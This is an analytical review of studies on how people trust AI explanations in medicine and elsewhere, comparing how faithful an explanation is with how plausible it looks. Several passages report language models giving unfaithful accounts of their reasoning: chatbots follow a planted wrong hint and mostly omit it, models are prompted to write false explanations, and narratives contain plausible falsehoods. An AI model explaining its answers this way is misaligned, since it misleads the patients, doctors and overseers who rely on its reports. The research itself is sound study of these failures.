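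The texts were also unfaithful, largely because of how they were produced. Xu and colleagues used a separate classifier to make the diagnosis, then gave GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis and asked for reasons. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier, so it could name the features the classifier had used only by coincidence. They asked only for visible signs that supported the diagnosis, so a reader would not learn of any evidence against it. A plausible text of this kind belongs in cell C (unfaithful and aligned).

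### Were the physicians more resistant?

The same study gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin diseases and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, compared with about 79% for the AI.

The physicians improved by 25.8 points with the bare prediction, 21.6 with a heatmap, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with text. Text had helped laypeople most but helped physicians least, although the difference between text and the bare prediction could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by about 0 to 2 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to the AI's errors.

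The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this because the physicians had so little accuracy to lose. If they were right about 11.5% of the time on the images that the AI got wrong, following it every time would have lowered their accuracy on those images by only 11.5 points. A physician who changes her answer from "psoriasis" to the AI's equally wrong "Lyme disease" has deferred to the AI, but her accuracy stays at zero. The laypeople had only two options, so any switch to the AI's wrong answer was a switch from the right one and lowered their accuracy.

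The study's supplement appears to claim the opposite, that physicians' performance dropped when the advice was wrong. But the figure it cites compares the effect of wrong advice with that of right advice. Right advice helped the physicians a great deal, so the figure would be large even if wrong advice had done no harm.

Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, who make a fairer comparison because they saw the same kind of photographs. Participants were classed as "deferential" if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease. Both differences were significant.

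This measure also mixes deference with lack of skill. A physician who ignores the AI might have an 11.5% chance of being right about any image. If the AI is wrong about two images, she has a 78% chance of being wrong about both, and she could then count as deferential without having followed it. More knowledgeable people would look less deferential just because they know more answers. Counting how often each person adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would have avoided this problem.

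The physicians' resistance also seemed to depend on whether they had to make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. Among those who saw text, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 points higher when its answer came first. But 153 physicians divided among eight groups is about 19 per group, so the increase amounts to three or four people. Spillner and colleagues found the opposite in the experiment on university dropouts, where people who answered first were more likely to accept wrong advice. Doctors may have better grounds for defending their first answer than people guessing whether a stranger will graduate. Neither result is strong enough to settle how hospitals should present AI advice.

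Xu's own interpretation, as Columbia DBMI reports it, is that experts can check a classifier's explanation against what they already know, whereas for less experienced people the explanation becomes part of the evidence. This is plausible, and the laypeople's results support the claim about less experienced people. Testing the claim about experts would require a task that the experts can do.

### Radiologists who saw the reasoning

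Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, come closer to providing one. They gave 101 American radiologists, with an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience, 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three GPT-4 outputs: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

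The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI, 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the short answer. The paper concludes that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

It also reports how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model, depending on whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct:

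| Output | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

The radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses much more often with the reasoning than with the list, but no more often than with the short answer, which gave almost no explanation. The percentages and group sizes imply that they agreed with 28 of 92 wrong diagnoses with the reasoning (30%) and 34 of 120 with the short answer (28%). The list therefore seems to have made them less likely to reject an error. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness, so that doctors stop thinking of others.

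The same calculation explains why radiologists were more accurate with the reasoning than with the short answer. They agreed with a right diagnosis in 340 of 460 assessments with the reasoning (73.9%) and in 320 of 480 with the short answer (66.7%). This difference of 7.2 points is the entire gap in accuracy between the two groups. Much of it arose because GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a short answer. When the researchers looked only at cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant benefit.

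The table also fits poorly with the claim that experts follow alignment. If they did, an incorrect explanation should have made them less willing to agree. This happened for right diagnoses with the short answer and the list, but not with the reasoning. For wrong diagnoses, agreement was higher when the explanation was incorrect. Some of these figures come from only two or three cases, so the differences may reflect the cases more than the explanations. But the table shows no sign that these radiologists relied mainly on whether an explanation was correct.

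### Why text can mislead in one trial and help in another

The two studies' findings on text written by language models seem to conflict. In the skin study, such text misled laypeople and helped physicians least, while in the radiology study it gave the best results. There are several reasons why both findings can be true.

The skin study and the radiology study compared text with different alternatives. With text, the primary care physicians in the skin study improved by 17.7 points, more than the radiologists' 12.2, but text still came last there because the bare prediction did even better. The radiology study compared the reasoning with a list that made doctors worse at rejecting errors, and with a short answer that was slightly less accurate to begin with.

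The two studies also generated their texts differently. GPT-4V had to justify a diagnosis it received from another model, so a wrong diagnosis could come with a good description of the skin. In the radiology study, GPT-4 wrote the reasoning and the diagnosis together. None of its wrong diagnoses came with a correct explanation, so a knowledgeable reader could find a mistake in the text whenever the diagnosis was wrong, though this does not show that the reasoning was faithful.

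Finally, the readers differed. Radiologists can check whether a scan shows what the text describes, whereas the laypeople had read a one-page guide. An error in the text is useful only to readers who can detect it. To separate these explanations, a study would have to give both kinds of text to both kinds of reader, with the same cases and diagnoses.

### Smaller studies and real work

In a trial on insulin doses, developers made a neural network's explanations agree more closely with doctors. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explained the network's recommendations by listing the factors that had raised or lowered the dose. A panel of experts reviewed the lists, and the researchers added penalties to the explanation method for results that conflicted with medical knowledge. The overlap between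 the ten highest-ranked factors and the experts' own choices rose from 58.6% to 80.6%.

In one case, the original explanation showed that a patient's rising blood sugar, combined with a reduced insulin dose, had lowered the recommended dose. This makes no medical sense, so the researchers treated it as an error, and the revised method showed the opposite effect. But the penalties changed only the explanation, not the network. If the network did react this way, the original explanation was faithful and the revision hid a flaw that a doctor would want to know about. We cannot tell from the higher scores for alignment and correctness whether it did.

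Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 patients. Their average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 when they also saw the explanation. The last improvement was not significant, but their confidence rose from 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10. In ten further cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with nonsensical ones by shuffling the factors and their effects. The benefit shrank or turned into harm, so the explanations' content mattered. The effect was strongest among the four junior clinicians, who were the least able to reject the nonsense.

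Other trials with doctors have found that explanations add little to a prediction. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. The increase from adding the maps was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

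*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. AI recommendations influenced their choices, but adding an explanation did not increase that influence. Doctors who said they found the explanations useful were no more affected by them than the rest, another case in which reported trust did not match reliance. More experienced doctors responded to the AI in much the same way as less experienced ones.

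All these trials used written cases or stored images, so the results might not hold at work. An earlier experiment outside medicine had found that explanations were useful to professional fraud analysts who reviewed online purchases with the help of a model. In a 2024 paper presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated that experiment but removed several simplifications to make the task more like the analysts' real job. They found no evidence that the explanations helped.

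### How far experts follow alignment

The evidence at most partly supports the claim that experts rely more on a model when its explanations match what they know. The doctors and students in the chest X-ray trial agreed more with suggestions whose explanations were correct, and the clinicians in the insulin trial did worse when explanations were nonsensical. But the hospital clinicians barely discounted a biased model whose maps highlighted irrelevant regions, and the radiologists' agreement with GPT-4 did not consistently depend on whether its explanation was correct.

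One possible reason is that a doctor forms her own diagnosis and compares it with the model's. If the two agree, she may not read the explanation, and if she is sure the model is wrong, a sensible explanation may not change her mind. The explanation would then matter mainly when she is undecided. This is a guess, because none of these trials reports results separately for undecided doctors.

There is better evidence that laypeople use other cues. They followed fluent text more than heatmaps, even when dermatologists thought the text was poor. Doctors and medical students also preferred text, and they agreed with it too readily when the AI was wrong. Expertise seems to reduce the influence of a well-written explanation but not eliminate it.

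These trials cannot show whether experts ignore faithfulness, because none of them varied it separately or told participants how faithful an explanation was. A benefit from correct explanations also does not mean that faithful ones would help. Faithfulness may not matter much for a decision about one patient. If a text explanation points out the edge of a collapsed lung that a doctor had overlooked, she can see it for herself and treat the patient, even if the classifier based its prediction only on the drain.

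The harm comes later, once she has read fifty such explanations, all correct, and reasonably believes that the classifier looks for the edge of the lung. When it reports no pneumothorax in a patient who has not yet had a drain, she will have good reason, as far as she knows, to believe the report.

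## Explanations that language models write for their own answers

In the chest X-ray and skin trials, one program made the prediction and another wrote the text that explained it. A chatbot does both. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no information about how it arrived at that answer. The explanation is usually fluent and plausible, but it comes without anything like an F-score, so someone who reads a sensible explanation cannot tell whether it belongs in cell A (faithful and aligned) or cell C (unfaithful and aligned).

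### How faithful the explanations are

One way to catch an unfaithful explanation is to plant a hint in the question and check whether the explanation mentions it. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions from medical exams and added a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of the runs with a wrong hint, and the other two chatbots' explanations almost never did. An explanation that gives medical reasons for an answer that came from the hint is a clear example of cell C.

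The researchers also asked each chatbot to quote the part of the question behind each step of its reasoning, then blanked out one quoted part at a time. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness because an exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model that uses all of them may not need any particular one.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) scores the faithfulness of a model's explanations by comparing the concepts they mention with the concepts that most affect its answers. But Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests based on altering the input are poorly suited to language models. The same question can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change an answer. Even asking for an explanation can affect the answer being explained. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*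 (2025) adds that nobody can reliably evaluate faithfulness without access to the system's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that the explanations language models write for their own answers help to predict a model's behaviour in a classification task, and that they contain information which cannot be worked out from the model's inputs and outputs alone. It also found that some were highly misleading. So a reader may know that such explanations are somewhat faithful on average without knowing whether the one they are reading is faithful.

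A plausible explanation should then raise confidence only slightly. If a fifth of a model's explanations are faithful and the rest give whatever reasons people expect, reading a plausible one should raise the confidence of the judge in the worked example from 80% to 83%.

### Side by side and alone

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) tested whether people trust unfaithful explanations less. They asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters using AI assistants to choose a headline. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggested the headlines in response to 11 kinds of prompt. Some prompts asked the model to explain its suggestion, and two asked it for a purposely false explanation.

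Participants first rated each response separately. Their agreement with "I trust this assistant" averaged close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the prompts (p = 0.60). They then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness, placing the false explanations below the ordinary ones but above responses that gave no reason and only assured the reader that the model had thought carefully.

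Sharma and colleagues conclude that people can identify misleading explanations when they have others to compare them with, but are poor at it otherwise. The method may explain part of this difference, since people must express even a slight preference when ranking, and ratings near the top of a scale leave little room for differences. But chatbot users normally see one response at a time, so the ratings better reflect what happens in practice.

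Sharma and colleagues assumed, without measuring faithfulness, that the ordinary explanations reflected the model's actual reasoning. They acknowledge this as a key limitation. If the ordinary explanations were also unfaithful, participants were comparing two kinds of unfaithful explanation, one of which was probably less plausible because the model had to invent a false reason. The ranking could then reflect alignment with what people know, as in the tweet study with random words. Each prompt also produced its own headline, so some participants may have ranked the headlines rather than the explanations.

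In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) also used side-by-side comparisons, but with truthful information about where each answer came from. Participants compared a good answer with a limited one, then saw the pair again with notes. One note warned that a response had "no traceable origin". Participants trusted the good answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them.

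This large improvement suggests that people do use information about an answer's origins when it is given in plain words. However, six of the 21 participants made 180 of the 300 comparisons, and nobody saw the pair twice without notes. Some participants also dismissed the sources as irrelevant to subjective questions. The notes were also more like a warning label than like the explanations that chatbots write for their own answers.

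### Answers that readers cannot check

People who can check an answer may ignore its explanation, which would make a misleading explanation look harmless. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, therefore used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. They recruited high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem. Differences between groups should therefore come mainly from the explanations.

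Each participant judged eight answers by the language model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the text the model generates before it answers, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation that argued for the answer, and the fifth saw a two-sided explanation that argued for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations.

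Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of the answers people accepted that were actually wrong. This is different from the share of wrong answers that people accepted, but one can be calculated from the other. With no explanation, participants accepted 57.3% of the answers, and 47.3% of those were wrong, so accepted wrong answers made up 0.573 × 0.473 ≈ 27% of all answers. Since half of all answers were wrong, participants accepted about 54% of the wrong ones. The full results were:

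| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |

The paper's other figures imply that the answer-only group accepted 53% of wrong answers, though these figures seem to leave out one more person from that group.

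Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that they increased false trust, but by the paper's own measure, false trust was highest with no explanation. Compared with no explanation, the one-sided explanation made people accept about 4 percentage points more of the wrong answers but about 14 points more of the right ones, so a smaller share of what they accepted was wrong. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues suggest that people who saw only the answer did not know enough to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is probably true, but it means that the explanations helped somewhat.

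The false-trust measure also depends heavily on the model's accuracy. If the model were right 97% of the time, as in the Harvard study, and people accepted answers at the same rates, false trust with one-sided explanations would be about 2% instead of 44%. Readers would be no better at spotting an error, though. The share of wrong answers accepted is more useful for comparing explanations across models.

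None of these differences is very certain. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 54% and 58% is about four answers and could easily be due to chance. The increase in how many right answers people accepted would just reach significance for the trace and the one-sided explanation (p ≈ 0.03 and 0.04) if every judgment were independent, but each person made eight judgments, so they probably weren't.

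The participants' opinions of the explanations are more relevant to faithfulness. After each problem, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations and only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, even though the one-sided explanations came from a model that had not produced the answer. The traces came from R1, which had produced it, though they too may not be faithful records of its computation. Readers seem to have judged how well an explanation accounted for the answer, since that was all they could see.

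People also relied too much on whether a trace seemed helpful. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful, compared with 36% when they did not. Based on the paper's figures, about 55% of the answers with helpful traces were right, compared with 44% of the others, so people treated a helpful trace as much stronger evidence than it was. But participants judged the answer before they rated the explanation, so they may sometimes have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

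### Arguments for and against

The two-sided explanation had the lowest false trust and the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. People who saw it accepted 57.3% of answers overall, the same share as the group without explanations, so they were better at choosing which answers to accept rather than just more suspicious. This makes sense if a one-sided explanation can give some support for any answer, while the strength of the objections in a two-sided one depends on whether the answer is right.

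Palod and colleagues write that only the two-sided explanation led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than they did with no explanation. In their table, the summary of the trace also did this, though by less. The full trace matched the two-sided explanation's overall accuracy of 60.4%. People who said they could not solve the problem depended most on the explanation, and they were slightly more accurate with the full trace (58.9%) than with the two-sided explanation (56.7%). The two-sided explanation did best among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time, perhaps because they knew enough to weigh the objections.

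The evidence that two-sided explanations protect people from errors is promising but weak. People accepted 47% of wrong answers when given two-sided explanations and 54% when given no explanation, but the p-value for this difference is about 0.3. The p-value for the difference between two-sided and one-sided explanations is about 0.1. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of answers to commonsense questions and found that arguments written by language models changed how plausible people thought an answer was, whether they read arguments for it, against it, or both. Two-sided explanations can therefore also persuade people.

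Nor does a two-sided explanation have to be faithful, since a good objection is useful however the model reached its answer.

### Missing steps and a confident tone

An explanation can also contain mistakes that a careful reader could find. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted such mistakes in explanations of moral judgments. Each of 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's verdict and reasoning on whether something was acceptable. The reasoning either had no planted mistake or had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

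| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust was closely correlated with agreement with the verdict (0.82), and Park and colleagues emphasize that trust follows agreement whatever the flaws in the reasoning. But contradictions and invented details lowered trust by about a point, so people did respond to flaws they could see. When explanations were flawed, trust averaged 1.99 among people who reported an error and 3.12 among those who did not, close to the 3.23 for reasoning without flaws. Part of that gap may exist because people who already distrusted AI looked harder for errors. Everyone had to look for an error before rating their trust, which probably made them more critical than ordinary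 users.

Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice and the most common in the real explanations the study examined from six models. Of the three flaws, they are probably the closest to the problem in cell C, because an explanation whose only flaw is leaving out the chest drain contains nothing false for a reader to notice.

The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations. Participants reported an error 40.5% of the time when the wording included terms such as "definitely" and "obvious", compared with 47.0% for the original wording and 50.4% for wording with "might" and "perhaps". Trust hardly changed (2.70, 2.70 and 2.56). Park and colleagues describe this as confident language suppressing error detection. However, the average for flawed explanations alone would be about 58%, so these figures seem to include clean explanations, where reporting an error was a mistake. Part of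 the effect may be that a confident tone made people less willing to report errors, whether or not there were any. The study says the effect was strongest for missing steps, where a small influence would matter most.

### Measuring faithfulness first and trust afterwards

An experiment could avoid the main weakness of Sharma and colleagues' study by measuring the faithfulness of real explanations and then asking people how much they trusted them. Afolabi and colleagues came closest to doing this. After testing the three chatbots with hints and deletions, they had each one answer 30 medical questions from a public forum. Ten laypeople rated the answers for trustworthiness and clarity, and five physicians rated them for accuracy, consistency, completeness and potential harm.

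The laypeople rated all three chatbots about equally well, while the physicians generally preferred ChatGPT. Claude was more open about hints, but the laypeople could not have taken this into account because the forum questions contained no hints. The physicians judged only qualities visible in the text, not faithfulness. The study measured faithfulness and trust on different answers, so it cannot show whether one affects the other.

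Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people can learn from experience which explanations to believe, but only with feedback. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers treat the two assistants as equally persuasive. Even with feedback, people learned only whether the assistant's answers were right, since nobody receives feedback on whether an explanation was faithful.

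### From chatbots to classifiers

Hospitals and banks can also use a language model to put a classifier's feature attributions into words. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added such text to seven kinds of visual explanation, including saliency maps, and found that people's reported trust rose by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. Trust rose more among people with less experience of these visualizations. Doctors and laypeople preferred text in the earlier trials, and that preference seems to apply here too.

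The text may also be less faithful than the attributions it describes. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found that the most frequent errors were "plausible falsehoods", statements that sound reasonable but contradict the attribution. For example, when GPT-4o mini described credit decisions, it always ranked the applicant's checking account status first, whatever its actual rank. Two small models were right only 71% to 76% of the time about whether a feature had raised or lowered the score, while larger models made far fewer errors.

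This matters most in cell B. If a classifier relies on the chest drain but a language model's explanation cites the lung edge because that is the expected feature, the explanation moves the classifier from cell B to cell C and hides the flaw. Using a more capable language model or showing the original map beside the text reduces this risk.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, gave well-written descriptions of a program that forecasts a household's electricity use to language models standing in for human readers. The descriptions did not improve the models' accuracy on any of five tasks, and they made the models worse at noticing when the program was working with unusual data and its forecasts were unreliable. People might be harder to mislead, because *Arguments that Alter Minds* found that language models respond more strongly to written arguments than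 people do.

The benefit of reasoning traces probably does not carry over to classifiers. A trace for a physics problem contains steps that a reader can follow and sometimes check, and these steps can influence the answer because the model generates them first. An image classifier has no such steps to show. Two-sided explanations could help people judge single diagnoses by including evidence against the prediction, which Xu and colleagues' one-sided texts left out. They would help someone decide whether to recommend the classifier only if the arguments were about what the classifier uses, which requires faithful information about it.

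The people in these studies also judged headlines, exam answers and moral verdicts, mostly one at a time and without knowing how accurate the model was. A regulator would have test results and many explanations. But researchers could use hints to study explanations in words with the same control that planted shortcuts give in studies of saliency maps. Claude admitted following a wrong hint about half the time and otherwise did not mention it, so researchers could collect both kinds of explanation from one model. They could show these to doctors and laypeople without the hint, label some as faithful or unfaithful, and ask whether the model should be recommended. An explanation that admitted following the hint would belong in cell B, and one that gave only medical reasons in cell C.
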